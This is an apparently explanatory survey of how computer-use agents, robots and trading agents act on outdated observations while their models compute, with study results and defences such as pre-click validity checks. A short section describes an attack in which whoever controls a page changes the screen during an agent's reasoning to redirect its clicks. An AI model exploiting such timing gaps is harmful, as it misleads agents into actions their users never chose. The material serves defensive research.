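| Data | A ticket price or an auction bid passes the user's limit; a rising share price falls; an item sells out | 10 of 10 |
| Expiring state | A one-time password runs out; a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs, times out | 10 of 10 |

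The researchers ran ten open-source agents on these pages and on five real ones: the eBay and Amazon homepage carousels, live prices on Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap, and a shared Google Sheets spreadsheet. The real sites produced the same pattern for layout and data but included no expiring states.

The three agents that coped with layout changes click by naming an element of the page, such as a particular button, which the browser then finds. If a banner pushes the button down, the click still reaches it, and if the button is gone, the click usually fails without hitting something else. Another agent, Midscene, also reads the page's structure but clicks by coordinates, and it failed every layout case. In these tests, how an agent acted mattered more than how it saw the page. However, naming the button doesn't help if the price changes while the button stays in place.

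These results don't measure how often agents go wrong in ordinary use, because the DynWeb pages change at a moment chosen to fall within the agent's thinking time. Some criteria for the real sites are also strict, since an agent fails if it reports a Bitcoin price a few seconds out of date.

*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives a better estimate of how often this happens. It recorded the screen ten times a second while an agent worked on 100 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, a version of the OSWorld benchmark. Something on the screen changed noticeably between the screenshot and the action in 17.4 per cent of steps. On these mostly quiet desktops, the area around the target changed in only 1.2 per cent of the actions that had a target, and some of those changes were surely harmless, such as a button changing colour. Even at that rate, an agent that makes 100 clicks has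 about a 70 per cent chance of acting on at least one changed target. The rate was much higher on busy web pages, where the target had changed in 15.9 per cent of cases when Su and colleagues ran their own system without its final check.

### When someone times the change

Someone who controls a web page, or a program already running on the same computer, could exploit the same gap by changing the screen while the agent is thinking. Xu showed that such changes can redirect clicks by agents built on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. This can happen even if the model makes no mistake in its reasoning, because the screenshot it used can show an ordinary page.

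A warning in the prompt is therefore a weak defence. When Jiang and colleagues told an agent to be careful about page updates, it failed as often as before, because it still chose its action based on the old observation. A defence has to check the page after the agent finishes reasoning.

### Checking just before the click

A *validity check* is a fast test, just before an action goes ahead, of whether the conditions that the action relies on still hold. Jiang and colleagues base their check on the page's structure. Once the agent observes the page, their software starts recording every element that appears, disappears, or changes its text or size, but ignores purely cosmetic changes such as a new background colour. If the software has recorded any changes by the time the agent is about to act, it cancels the action and tells the user that the page has changed. Otherwise the action goes ahead.

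Xu's method instead compares what is visible. It takes a fresh screenshot and stops the click if the 160-pixel square around the click point looks different, if more than 0.2 per cent of the pixels elsewhere have changed, or if a new window has opened with a word like "warning" in its title. The comparisons use ordinary image processing because asking a large model to look again would take about five seconds, as long as the original delay, and the screen could change again in that time.

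| | Page structure (Jiang and colleagues) | Pixels and windows (Xu) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes stopped | All, in 14 cases with ten runs each | All 180 that left a visible trace; 1 of 45 that left none |
| Time added per action | Under 0.05 s | Under 0.1 s |
| Main blind spot | Changes outside the web page | Changes that alter few or no pixels |

Neither check can happen at the same moment as the click. In Jiang and colleagues' system, about 0.13 seconds pass between the last look and the action. They tried to time changes to fall within this gap in two series of 1,000 trials, and succeeded twice in one series and three times in the other. If relevant accidental changes arrive at random at an average rate of λ per second, the chance of at least one in a window of *w* seconds is 1 − exp(−λ*w*). On a page with one such change every 20 seconds on average, shortening the window from 6.5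 seconds to 0.13 reduces that chance from 28 to 0.7 per cent. With one every two seconds, the chance falls from 96 to 6 per cent.

The browser could completely prevent the page from changing unnoticed between an agent's last look and its action. Jiang and colleagues propose that an agent submit each action with a precondition, such as the identity and position of the button. The browser would carry out the action only if the precondition still held, and would otherwise prompt the agent to look again. Current browsers have no such feature. An agent could also check the page after acting and correct any mistake, but that takes another model call per step and can't undo an irreversible purchase.

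A check can achieve perfect interception by stopping the agent at every change, so its rate of false alarms matters just as much. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that refreshing advertisements and harmless widgets can set off their monitor. Xu found no false alarms in 30 ordinary trials, but with so few trials the true rate could be as high as 10 per cent. Those trials also took place on a quiet desktop.

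The pixel check made the agent less successful on busier screens. When Su and colleagues rebuilt it and ran it on 49 tasks with changing web pages, the agent's success rate fell from 39.5 to 33.3 per cent. On live dashboards, the rate fell from 70.4 to 51.9 per cent. Dashboards refresh constantly, and the check couldn't distinguish a harmless refresh from one that made the click wrong, so it kept sending the agent back to think again. The check was also slower than in the original tests, adding 1.4 seconds to each click on desktop tasks.

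The pixel check can also miss harmful changes. It failed when a page changed what a button did without changing how it looked. It could miss a new price too, because 0.2 per cent of the pixels on a full-HD screen is a patch about 64 pixels square, and a single changed digit some distance from the Buy button covers far less than that.

A check on page structure would catch the new digit, but it can fail when the agent's copy of the structure is already out of date. In *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 38 live websites and collected 225 elements whose value in the code disagreed with the value on the screen. Among them were price tickers, clocks and counters that had changed within seconds of the software reading the code. Given both versions, models followed the outdated code in up to 88 per cent of such cases, although they could usually read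 the correct value from the picture alone. If monitoring starts after the value has changed, it misses the change, and the check approves an action based on the old value.

Agents rarely recover from such a mistake. When Zhang and colleagues introduced one such conflict at the first step of longer tasks, the agents recovered in at most 3 per cent of cases. Of the four remedies they tested, only one reduced both wrong actions and failed tasks. It compared the code with the picture and took a new reading when the two disagreed.

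The best check would test the fact that the decision depends on. For the ticket, that is whether the price is still at most $600. This check would ignore the advertisements and catch the changed digit, but somebody has to work out which facts matter for each action.

### What a restart costs

When a check stops an action, the agent usually has to think again, and the screen can change during the new thought too. Suppose relevant changes arrive at random at an average rate of λ per second, and each one forces the agent to start again. A thought of length *T* finishes only if no change arrives during it, which has a probability of exp(−λ*T*). The agent therefore needs exp(λ*T*) attempts on average, and a change ends all but the last. That makes exp(λ*T*) − 1 changes, which arrive 1/λ seconds apart on average, so the expected time to finish is

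$$\frac{e^{\lambda T} - 1}{\lambda}$$

This assumes that the agent notices each change immediately. If it notices only after it has finished thinking, for example by checking the screen just before it clicks, every failed attempt takes the full *T* seconds and the expected time is *T* exp(λ*T*). The table uses the average gap of 6.5 seconds from the OSWorld measurement, and half that gap for comparison.

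| Average time between relevant changes | 6.5 s of thought, restart at once | 6.5 s of thought, check at the end | 3.25 s of thought, restart at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s (λ = 0.05) | 7.7 s | 9.0 s | 3.5 s |
| 5 s (λ = 0.2) | 13.3 s | 23.9 s | 4.6 s |
| 2 s (λ = 0.5) | 49.6 s | 168 s | 8.2 s |

On the quietest of these screens, restarting adds little more than a second. On the busiest, a decision that needs 6.5 seconds of thought takes about 50 seconds and 25 restarts. It takes more than three times as long if the agent doesn't notice changes until it has finished thinking. Halving the thinking time on the busiest screen makes the agent six times faster. Regular changes can be worse than random ones. If a carousel moves exactly every five seconds and each move forces the agent to start over, it never finishes a decision that needs 6.5 seconds of thought.

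Chen and Wang compared restarting with two alternatives, which were to keep the original action or to update only the part of it that had gone out of date. The agent, running on the model Qwen3.8-27B, had to click a balloon or type in a code. The figures are successes out of 100 trials:

| What happens on the screen | Keep the action | Restart the model | Update the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
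| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps once, then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

Restarting works when the screen changes once and then settles. If the balloon keeps moving, it will have moved again by the time the agent has rethought its action. In the slowest case, a movement of just six pixels triggered a restart that made the agent certain to miss, although its original click would certainly have hit the balloon. An agent should therefore restart only if the change would make the pending action fail.

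The software reads the balloon's new position from the latest screenshot and puts it into the click that the model has already chosen. This update takes a median of 1.2 milliseconds, while a restart added up to 6.1 seconds. To separate the benefit of using the newer position from that of speed, Chen and Wang kept the model call and the time of the click the same and changed only which screenshot supplied the position. At 4 pixels per second or more, every click based on the first screenshot missed and every click based on the latest one hit.

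Updates are less widely useful than the table suggests, because Chen and Wang had to write a separate rule for each kind of task. An update also keeps the decision and changes only its details. If the ticket has become too expensive, finding the new position of the Buy button doesn't help, because the agent should no longer press it.

### A small model that watches the screen

An agent can react to a change during its reasoning only if something is monitoring the screen at that time. Li and Shi's system captures about three frames a second between steps, transcribes speech, and passes the frames and text to the agent with its next screenshot. On DynaCU-Bench, a set of 100 browser tasks with videos, meetings, pop-ups and other moving content, this improved success by up to 48 percentage points. But because the new material arrives with the next screenshot, it can't change a decision that is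 already under way. Some developers train models to take in new observations while reasoning. Su and colleagues' NightWatch leaves the agent's model unchanged and adds a much smaller model that monitors the screen.

The watcher has 0.8 billion parameters. Simple software compares ten frames a second and calls the watcher when something has changed noticeably. The watcher then answers questions from a fixed list of 16, such as whether a new dialog has appeared or whether the button is still there, and gives a probability for each answer. It never chooses what the agent does. Fixed thresholds turn its answers into one of three interventions:

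- While the agent reasons, NightWatch *interrupts* it if a new dialog, an error or a different page has probably appeared. It cancels the reasoning and gives the agent a new screenshot. In one test, the agent was thinking about an alarm on a server dashboard when a second server turned red. NightWatch interrupted it, and the agent dealt with the new alarm in time.
- Just before an action, NightWatch *voids* it if the target has probably gone, changed or disappeared behind something else. In a colour-matching game, the agent took 5.8 seconds to choose the cyan square, and by then the squares had rotated. NightWatch discarded the click, which would have landed on orange.
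- After an action, NightWatch *wakes* the agent as soon as the screen has settled, instead of letting it wait for a fixed time. When the agent installed an extension from a command line, it got its next screenshot 1.1 seconds after the command finished.

NightWatch interrupts at most twice and voids at most twice per step, so a page that never stops changing can't make the agent restart endlessly.

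The third intervention addresses a different kind of lost time. Su and colleagues define the time wasted at step *k*, in slightly simplified notation, as

$$W_k = \max(0,\; t_{k+1} - r_k) + c\,(P_k + S_k)$$

where *r* is the time at which the screen has finished responding to the action and *t* with the subscript *k* + 1 is the time of the next screenshot. *P* is 1 if that screenshot comes too early and 0 otherwise, *S* is 1 if the action was stale and 0 otherwise, and *c* is the time lost to a step of either kind. If a page is ready 1.2 seconds after a click, an agent that waits 3 seconds wastes 1.8. An agent that waits 1 second sees a half-loaded page and may waste a whole step. No fixed wait suits every action. In the OSWorld runs, half of all responses settled within 1.22 seconds, but one in a hundred took 15.8 seconds or more.

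It is hard to judge whether a screen has settled, because a page can stop changing for a moment and then continue loading. The researchers therefore labelled a frame in their training recordings as settled only if nothing significant changed in the following second.

They tested NightWatch with MiMo-V2.6-Flash, a large model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, on the 100 desktop tasks and on the 49 DynaCU-Bench tasks that don't need sound:

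| | Usual loop | With NightWatch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time wasted, OSWorld-Verified | 16.3% | 7.7% |
| Time outside reasoning per task, OSWorld-Verified | 197 s | 133 s |
| Total time per task, OSWorld-Verified | 666 s | 615 s |
| Success, OSWorld-Verified | 66.3% | 68.0% |
| Success, DynaCU-Bench | 39.5% | 44.2% |

The share of wasted time on the desktop fell by 53 per cent, but this is weak evidence about stale clicks. NightWatch interrupted the agent there only about once every two tasks and voided an action about once every 33 tasks, so most of the saving came from shorter waits. Total time fell by only 8 per cent because reasoning takes up most of it.

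The web tasks are a better test of interrupting and voiding. The gain of 4.7 percentage points is about as large as the variation between repeated runs, and with a smaller agent, Qwen3.8-27B, success stayed at 34.7 per cent. Removing one intervention at a time gives stronger evidence. Without voiding, the share of clicks on changed targets rose from 3.6 to 15.9 per cent and success fell to 36.1 per cent. Without interrupting, success fell to 30.6 per cent and each task took about 20 seconds longer. That fits the restart calculation, in which an agent that notices changes only at the end loses much more time. On live dashboards, where the pixel check had done so much damage, NightWatch raised success from 70.4 to 81.5 per cent. A watcher that can recognise a harmless refresh seems worth its extra computation on such pages.

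### Screens that change faster than the agent thinks

NightWatch doesn't make the agent's reasoning faster. On 21 of the 49 web tasks, the agent failed in every run with or without it, and most of those runs ran out of time. The model spent 9.1 seconds per action on these tasks, and the message or game piece it needed often disappeared sooner. If the screen changes faster than the agent can choose an action, every action is out of date when it arrives, including those chosen after a restart.

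An agent can sometimes do its thinking before the screen changes. *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (Dong, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses quiet periods to list what might appear next and how to respond to each possibility. When something appears, the same model only has to pick the matching entry, which takes about 325 milliseconds, compared with 567 for a full response. In the main test, a prompt asked for one of three keys and disappeared after 650 milliseconds. The usual loop pressed the right key in time in 50 per cent of trials, and the prepared agent did so in 79 per cent. Neither pressed a wrong key, and the prepared agent is designed to do nothing if no entry matches or the deadline has passed.

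The prepared answers helped only because the agent still looked at the prompt. An agent that pressed keys on a schedule without looking never succeeded, and neither did one that predicted the next steps but still wrote a full response at the last moment. The method also needs a short list of possible events. On a broader set of web tasks, it did about as well overall as an agent that simply reacted, because the right response often depended on something the model couldn't have listed beforehand.

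## Robots that move while the model computes

An agent on a computer can leave the mouse pointer still while its model computes, but a robot arm typically needs a new motor command 20 to 50 times a second. The model that chooses these commands often takes longer than the interval between them. If the robot stops to wait for the model, its motion becomes jerky. If it keeps moving, its own movement makes the last observation out of date, even when nothing else in the room moves.

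### Action chunks

Many robots now run on a *vision-language-action model*, which takes camera images, a written instruction and usually the robot's current joint positions, and outputs motor commands. Developers start with a model already trained on images and text, then train it on recordings of robots at work. π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, is a widely studied example. Dong and colleagues report that general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra also began to issue low-level robot commands in 2026, although they are still worse at handling objects than at other tasks.

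These models usually predict a short sequence of commands at once, called an *action chunk*:

$$A_t = [a_t,\, a_{t+1},\, \ldots,\, a_{t+H-1}]$$

*H* is the number of commands in the chunk. The robot normally carries out only the first few before it switches to a newer chunk. In *When Delay Meets Drift*, Liu and Thapa Magar (2026) ran π0.5 in simulation at 20 commands per second with chunks of 50 commands. Each chunk could have lasted 2.5 seconds, but the model replaced it after 10 commands, or half a second.

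Chunks spread the computing time of one model call over many commands. They also limit the build-up of small errors, as Agouzoul (2026) explains in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*. But the robot doesn't look again within a chunk. Even if the model took no time, the last of those ten commands would rely on an image 450 milliseconds old.

Computing time comes on top of that and varies widely with hardware and software. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *VLASH*, computed a π0.5 chunk in 32 milliseconds on an RTX 4090 graphics card after optimising the software. Liu and Thapa Magar took 221 milliseconds on an older RTX 3080. On a real two-armed robot, Jiang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *FutureRTC*, measured a total of about 170 milliseconds: 99 for the model, 40 for the local network, and the rest for data processing and logging.

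### Stopping to compute or computing on the move

A robot under *synchronous* control stands still while the model computes the next chunk of commands, whereas one under *asynchronous* control keeps executing the previous chunk. The timeline below assumes 20 commands per second, ten commands per chunk and 0.2 seconds to compute each chunk.

| Time | Robot that stops to compute | Robot that computes on the move |
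|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Takes an image and stands still | Takes an image and continues the old chunk |
| 0.2 s | Starts the new chunk from the position in the image | Switches to the new chunk, although its arm has moved since the image |
| 0.5 s | Continues the chunk | Takes the next image and continues the chunk |
| 0.7 s | Takes the next image and stands still | Switches to the next chunk |
| 0.9 s | Starts the next chunk | Continues the chunk |

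When the model takes 0.2 seconds to compute, the moving robot skips the first four commands of its new chunk because the time for them has passed. The fifth command may not fit the arm's position after following the old chunk, so the arm can jerk. Agouzoul distinguishes this jump between chunks from two other problems: the model planned from an old image, and the robot can't correct its course until the next chunk.

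Stopping the arm while the model computes keeps it where the image shows it, but everything else in the room has had 0.2 seconds to move. On both robots, the commands are between 0.2 and 0.65 seconds old when they take effect.

How much the delay matters depends on how far things move during it, which is their speed multiplied by the delay. A person's hand moving towards the robot's arm at 1 metre per second covers 20 centimetres in 0.2 seconds. If the arm is also moving towards the hand at half a metre per second, the gap between them is 30 centimetres narrower than in the image. By the last command of the chunk, the gap is almost a metre narrower.

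Computing on the move also shortens the robot's reaction time, but by less than one might expect. A sudden event can affect the robot's behaviour only after the next image and the computing that follows it. If computing takes *L* and the robot spends *D* on each chunk, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FASTER*, derive these reaction times for an event at a random moment:

| | Average | Worst case | Average in the example | Worst case in the example |
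|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops to compute | 1.5*L* + 0.5*D* | 2*L* + *D* | 0.55 s | 0.9 s |
| Computes on the move | *L* + 0.5*D* | *L* + *D* | 0.45 s | 0.7 s |

The average saving is only half the computing time, but the robot gains much more by looking more often. If it starts each computation as soon as the last one ends, *D* shrinks to *L* and the worst case falls to 2*L*, or 0.4 seconds. Tang and colleagues calculated that this reduces the worst case from 559 milliseconds to 59 for π0.5 on a fast graphics card.

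### A moved camera makes delay more dangerous

Liu and Thapa Magar tested how the harm from a delay depends on other conditions. They gave π0.5 ten simulated tasks that each required picking up a black bowl and putting it on a plate. They turned the main camera around the table by 0, 30, 45 or 60 degrees and delayed the commands by 0, 50, 100, 200 or 400 milliseconds. They ran each of the 20 combinations from the same 200 starting situations, for a total of 4,000 episodes.

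An episode counted as a safety violation if the robot pushed an uninvolved object more than 2 centimetres, or pressed on such an object, a fixture or the table with a force of more than 150 newtons (roughly the weight of 15 kilograms).

| Share of episodes with a violation | No delay | 200 ms | 400 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera as in training | 4.5% | 4.0% | 8.0% |
| Turned by 30° | 7.5% | 8.0% | 17.5% |
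| Turned by 45° | 6.0% | 13.5% | 35.5% |
| Turned by 60° | 21.5% | 37.5% | 58.5% |

A delay of 400 milliseconds added 3.5 percentage points when the camera was positioned as in training. When the camera was turned by 60 degrees, the same delay added 37 points, and the success rate fell from 57.5 to 6 per cent. In one episode, the robot completed its task safely with either the delay or the turned camera alone. With both, its arm swept across the table, knocked another bowl 19 centimetres and pressed on the table with a force of 201 newtons.

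Liu and Thapa Magar measure the interaction between the two conditions by subtracting their separate effects from their joint effect:

$$I = R(E,C) - R(E,0) - R(0,C) + R(0,0)$$

*R* is the violation rate, *E* is the turn of the camera, *C* is the delay, and 0 means no turn or no delay. *I* would be zero if the two effects added up. For 60 degrees and 400 milliseconds, *I* is 58.5 − 21.5 − 8.0 + 4.5 = 33.5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 25 to 43. It was positive in all ten tasks.

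If a developer tested the turned camera only on fast hardware, and the slow hardware only with the usual camera, adding the two effects would predict a violation rate of 25 per cent for the combination, less than half the actual rate. The problem also occurs on computers that aren't unusually slow. At 200 milliseconds, slightly less than π0.5 needs on the RTX 3080, the combination already raised the violation rate by 16.5 percentage points more than the sum of the two effects.

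The risks compound, perhaps because the turned camera and the delay use up the same safety margin. Suppose a gripper would normally pass a cup with 5 centimetres to spare, but the turned camera shifts its path 3 centimetres towards the cup and the delay shifts it another 3. The gripper knocks the cup over only when both errors occur. If 2 per cent of episodes have less than 3 centimetres to spare and 20 per cent have less than 6, each error alone causes a violation in 2 per cent of episodes, and the two together cause violations in 20 per cent.

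More generally, let *F*(*u*) be the share of episodes in which an error of size *u* uses up the margin. If the errors from the camera and the delay add up, the interaction is

$$I = [F(u_E + u_C) - F(u_C)] - [F(u_E) - F(0)]$$

The interaction is positive if *F* rises more steeply as the error grows, which is plausible while most episodes can still tolerate more error. Once most episodes already fail, further error causes fewer additional failures, and the interaction can shrink.

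The experiment didn't measure these margins, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. Successive chunks became less consistent with each other as the camera turned further, which suggests that turning the camera made the model's commands less steady. But among episodes with the same camera angle, the delay didn't do the most harm in those with the least steady commands. An operator therefore couldn't rely on unsteady commands alone as a warning.

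The delay was simulated, which limits the result. The simulator stops while π0.5 computes, so the software held each chunk back by a fixed number of steps. Real delays vary, and an occasional long stall could do more harm than a steady 400 milliseconds. The simulated delay also gave the model no extra computation, whereas a model that really computes for longer might choose better commands. The tasks limit the result too, because they take place on a tabletop where little moves unless the robot moves it. The staleness came mostly from the robot's own movement, and people nearby would add to it.

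### Standing still on a busy pavement

A robot that stops to compute can still be in someone's way. In *RT-Safe*, a street simulation by Xu and colleagues, a delivery robot stands still while a vision-language model chooses one of 16 actions, such as walking 2 metres ahead, turning or waiting. On the hardest routes, the robot had 40.7 collisions per trip when the rest of the street kept moving during these pauses, 12.3 times as many as when the simulation paused too.

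The completion rate hardly changed, because most collisions don't end a trip. The robot can continue after hitting a pedestrian, but not after colliding with a vehicle. Vehicle collisions caused all the failed trips, 25 of 288 in the frozen street and 17 of 288 in the running one. The most severe collisions therefore didn't increase in the running street, and most of the overall increase came from contact with pedestrians. The share of trips completed without any collision, hazard or traffic violation fell from 19.8 per cent in the frozen street to 0.7 per cent, or two trips out of 288, in the running one.

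Most of the danger came from the time the robot spent standing still. On the hardest routes, it stood still for about 19 minutes of each trip and moved for about one, judging by the average response times and numbers of decisions. Across the eight models, response time multiplied by the number of decisions accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in collisions, while response time alone accounted for 78 per cent. This fits the idea that the total time spent standing still matters more than the length of each pause, though a comparison of eight models can't prove a cause.

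Anyone who chose a model by testing in a frozen street would also have chosen the wrong one. Inkling had the fewest collisions there, 1.2 per trip, but had 36.6 per trip when the street kept running. Claude Fable ranked in the middle in the frozen street and had the fewest collisions in the running one, 18.9 per trip. Grok went from 2.7 per trip to 78.4, the most of any model.

The simulator can count one long contact as several collisions, so the 40.7 collisions may represent far fewer encounters. It is unclear how many of those would injure anybody.

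A robot can also learn to choose actions that suit its delay. Xu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on recorded trips in which every decision took three seconds. The training rewarded progress and penalised collisions, whether the robot was moving or standing. On new maps with fewer pedestrians and the same three-second delay, the model had 2.0 collisions per 100 metres, compared with 17.8 without this training. The trained model advanced 2.9 metres per decision instead of 0.6, so it needed fewer pauses to cover the same distance.

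### Seconds of thought in a half-second window

Some developers put a language model in charge of a robot's existing skills. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) tested this arrangement for a humanoid that works beside people. The model receives a spoken command as text, checks the sensors and calls tools such as "walk forward" or "stop". It must also follow five safety rules. For example, it must limit the robot's speed to 30 per cent when a person is within a metre, and stop all movement when the person is within half a metre. If the camera disconnects, the robot must not move, and the test gives the model 500 milliseconds to react.

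Each model went through five sessions of 100 commands with the full record of the session in its prompt:

| Model | Median time per command | Slowest 5% took at least | Safety violations in 500 commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.4 s | 13.0 s | 19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.9 s | 9.9 s | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.9 s | 8.5 s | 0 |
| Qwen3 8B, on a local computer | 1.26 s | 1.66 s | 156 |

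Even the local model took two and a half times as long as the safety window, and the cloud models took roughly nine to twelve times as long. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 70 centimetres in half a second but more than 6 metres in 4.4 seconds. Someone may therefore reach the robot before the model detects that they are too close.

Choosing a faster model doesn't solve the problem, because the fastest one broke the rules most often. Shortening the session record cut the cloud models' delays to between 3.7 and 4.5 seconds, but it nearly doubled GPT-4o-mini's violations, from 3.8 to 7.2 per session. Without a cache for the unchanging part of the prompt, one early session with Claude had a median delay of 48 seconds and slowed down as the record grew.

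A model can also fail to finish its response. When the camera disconnected while a person was nearby, Gemini once called the stop tool hundreds of times without finishing, and the robot stopped responding to commands. The researchers then capped tool calls at 20 per command.

Bajrami and colleagues conclude that simple on-board software should enforce any rule with a clear trigger and a short deadline, stopping the robot without querying the model. The model could still handle decisions that allow a few seconds, such as how to hand over a knife. Even an on-board stop must begin early enough to leave room for braking.

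Most of this evidence comes from text sessions in which the researchers sent the models scripted commands and made-up sensor readings. They repeated the sessions in a physics simulation and tested only one rule, once, on the real robot. All four models are small and date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may follow the rules better, but they aren't necessarily faster. In the street simulation, which used models from 2026, the fastest still averaged about five seconds per decision.

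### Compensating for the delay

For vision-language-action models, whose delays are much shorter, researchers have developed several ways to compensate. Each deals with a different part of the problem.

**Real-time chunking** smooths the robot's movement from one chunk of commands to the next. While the model computes a new chunk, the robot carries out a known number of commands from the old one. The method fixes those commands as the start of the new chunk, and the model fills in only the rest. The original version needs extra computing, which raised the time per chunk from 29 to 50 milliseconds in one of Tang and colleagues' tests. A later version trains the model to continue from given commands and adds no delay. In both versions, the model still plans from an old image.

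**Forecasting the robot's position** goes further. Tang and colleagues' method, VLASH, adds the movements that the robot is about to make to its last measured position:

$$\hat{s}_{t+\Delta} = s_t + \sum_{k=0}^{\Delta-1} a_{t+k}$$

If the gripper is 10 centimetres from the edge of the table and two pending commands will each move it 1 centimetre further away, the model plans from 12 centimetres. Existing models made little use of the position data, so Tang and colleagues trained them on examples that paired one image with several later positions and the commands that suited each position.

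With VLASH, the robot model π0.5 returned 11 of 20 serves in table tennis against a person. It returned none when it stopped to compute, when it computed while moving without compensating for the delay, or when it used real-time chunking. Even with VLASH, the image shows the ball's earlier position rather than where it will be when the robot acts. The model can probably learn to predict a ball's flight from its training examples, but it can't learn to foresee someone suddenly reaching across the table.

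**Forecasting the image** addresses the old view as well. FutureRTC predicts what the model's image encoder would produce at the time of execution. It shifts the parts of the scene that the robot's movement will displace, then fills in whatever the movement will uncover. Jiang and colleagues show how much the image matters by adding one correction at a time to a small model, SmolVLA:

| Success rate in simulated tasks | Delay of 5 commands | Delay of 20 commands |
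|---|---|---|
| Old image and old position | 26.1% | 0.7% |
| Old image, forecast position | 45.9% | 5.8% |
| Forecast image and position | 74.1% | 67.5% |

The first row shows worse performance than ordinary asynchronous control would, because the robot started each chunk from its first command instead of skipping commands whose time had passed. The difference between the second and third rows is still large. But the forecast relies on earlier images and the robot's own commands, so a person who enters the scene during the delay won't appear in it.

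A method called A2C2 **corrects each command** using the latest image. It does this with a small network, which took 7 milliseconds in Agouzoul's tests, compared with 405 for the main model. Because the network only adjusts the existing plan, it may not be enough when the robot needs a different one, for example because somebody has taken the cup away.

**Producing the first command sooner** shortens the delay itself. Models like π0.5 start with random numbers and refine the whole chunk of commands over about ten rounds, so the robot receives nothing until the last round ends. Lu and colleagues found that the earliest commands settle after a few rounds. Their method, FASTER, finishes the first command in a single round, sends it immediately and refines the later ones while the robot is already moving. The model still has to process the images first, and the later commands still become outdated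 before the robot uses them.

### Which method works best

Developers usually report that their own method wins. Agouzoul's comparison is more neutral because it tests four methods by other researchers on the same models. The figures below are approximate success rates for SmolVLA on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks:

| Method | No delay | Delay of 20 commands |
|---|---|---|
| No compensation | 61% | 10–12% |
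| Real-time chunking, original version | 75% | 20% |
| Real-time chunking, trained version | 57–60% | 25–33% |
| VLASH, trained for long delays | 57–61% | 55–56% |
| A2C2 | 70% | 58% |

The original version of real-time chunking performed best at delays of up to two commands, and A2C2 performed best from four commands onwards. In a set of fast two-dimensional physics games, A2C2 performed best at almost every delay. With a delay of eight commands, it solved more than 90 per cent of the games, compared with less than 40 per cent without compensation for the delay. The trained version of real-time chunking also performed well despite delays in the games, but not on LIBERO, where the chunks were longer.

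The result for VLASH on LIBERO is probably too favourable, because Agouzoul, following the original developers' code, gave VLASH the robot's true future positions from recorded data, which a real robot wouldn't have. Jiang and colleagues found a clearer decline on LIBERO with π0.5, from 88.0 per cent at a delay of 5 commands to 74.5 per cent at 20. FutureRTC's score fell only from 94.2 to 88.5 per cent in the same tests, but Agouzoul's comparison didn't include it.

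VLASH also has to be trained for the delay the robot will actually have. In the games with longer chunks, training it for delays of up to 15 commands improved its results at long delays but lowered them by nearly 10 percentage points at short ones. This tradeoff is awkward for a robot on a shared server or a mobile network, where the delay changes from moment to moment. Agouzoul kept the delay constant within each test, so the comparison doesn't show how well any of the methods handles a changing delay.

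None of these results extends to delays of many seconds. The longest delay Agouzoul tested was 20 commands, which is one second on a robot that carries out 20 commands a second. On such a robot, a chunk of 50 commands runs out after 2.5 seconds. The models in the street simulation took between 5 and 43 seconds per decision on the hardest routes, so a robot that relied on them for new chunks would run out of commands before the next chunk arrived.

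## Trading when prices move before the order arrives

Other traders deliberately look for orders with outdated prices because they can profit by trading against them, whereas a person who steps in front of a slow robot does so by accident. Delay therefore costs more than it would if prices only moved at random.

### How a quote goes stale

Suppose a trading agent posts two standing offers, or *quotes*, on an exchange, one to buy 100 shares at $49.98 each and one to sell 100 at $50.02. The share is worth about $50.00, so the agent earns about 2 cents a share, or $2, whenever somebody accepts one of its quotes. Then good news raises the value to $50.12. The offer to sell at $50.02 is now a *stale quote*, and until the agent cancels it, a faster trader can buy the 100 shares for $10 less than they are worth. The agent would lose as much as it earns from five ordinary trades.

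Unlike a click, which takes effect as soon as it reaches the page, a quote takes effect when another trader accepts it, so its action age can keep growing long after the agent has finished thinking. Other traders are most eager to accept the quote when the price has moved against the agent.

An agent that wants to accept another trader's offer can miss a good price. If it reads the news and decides to buy at $50.02, a faster trader may already have taken that offer, leaving the next one at $50.12. The agent would then pay $50.12 with a *market order*, which accepts the best available price, but buy nothing with a *limit order* that caps the price at $50.02. The limit works as a validity check that the exchange carries out at the moment of the trade, so the price can't change between the check and the action. But unless the agent tells the exchange to cancel whatever doesn't trade immediately,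 the unfilled order becomes a new quote that can also go stale.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured how often traders race each other to stale quotes. Ordinary market data shows only the winners, so they used the messages that firms sent to the London Stock Exchange, which include failed attempts to trade or cancel. Each stock in the FTSE 100 index of large British companies had about one race a minute, and the most common length was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Six firms accounted for over 80 per cent of the wins and losses. The average race was worth only half the smallest step by which a price can change, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that such races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. Firms that post quotes have to recover their losses from these races, so they charge everyone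 else slightly more to trade.

### A simulation that charges for response time

*Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces HFTBench, a trading simulation in which a language model's response time affects the price it gets. HFTBench replays recorded prices second by second and gives every agent the same information: recent trading prices, the gap between the buying and selling prices on offer, the agent's cash and the time left in the session. When the gap exceeds 2 per cent, the simulator prompts the agents for a decision. It ranks them by response time and gives the faster ones better prices, with an advantage that shrinks linearly as time passes. It then waits a minute before checking for the next opportunity.

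The agents ran on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each started with $10,000 and traded on price data for Nvidia and Amazon from a single day, 5 August 2024.

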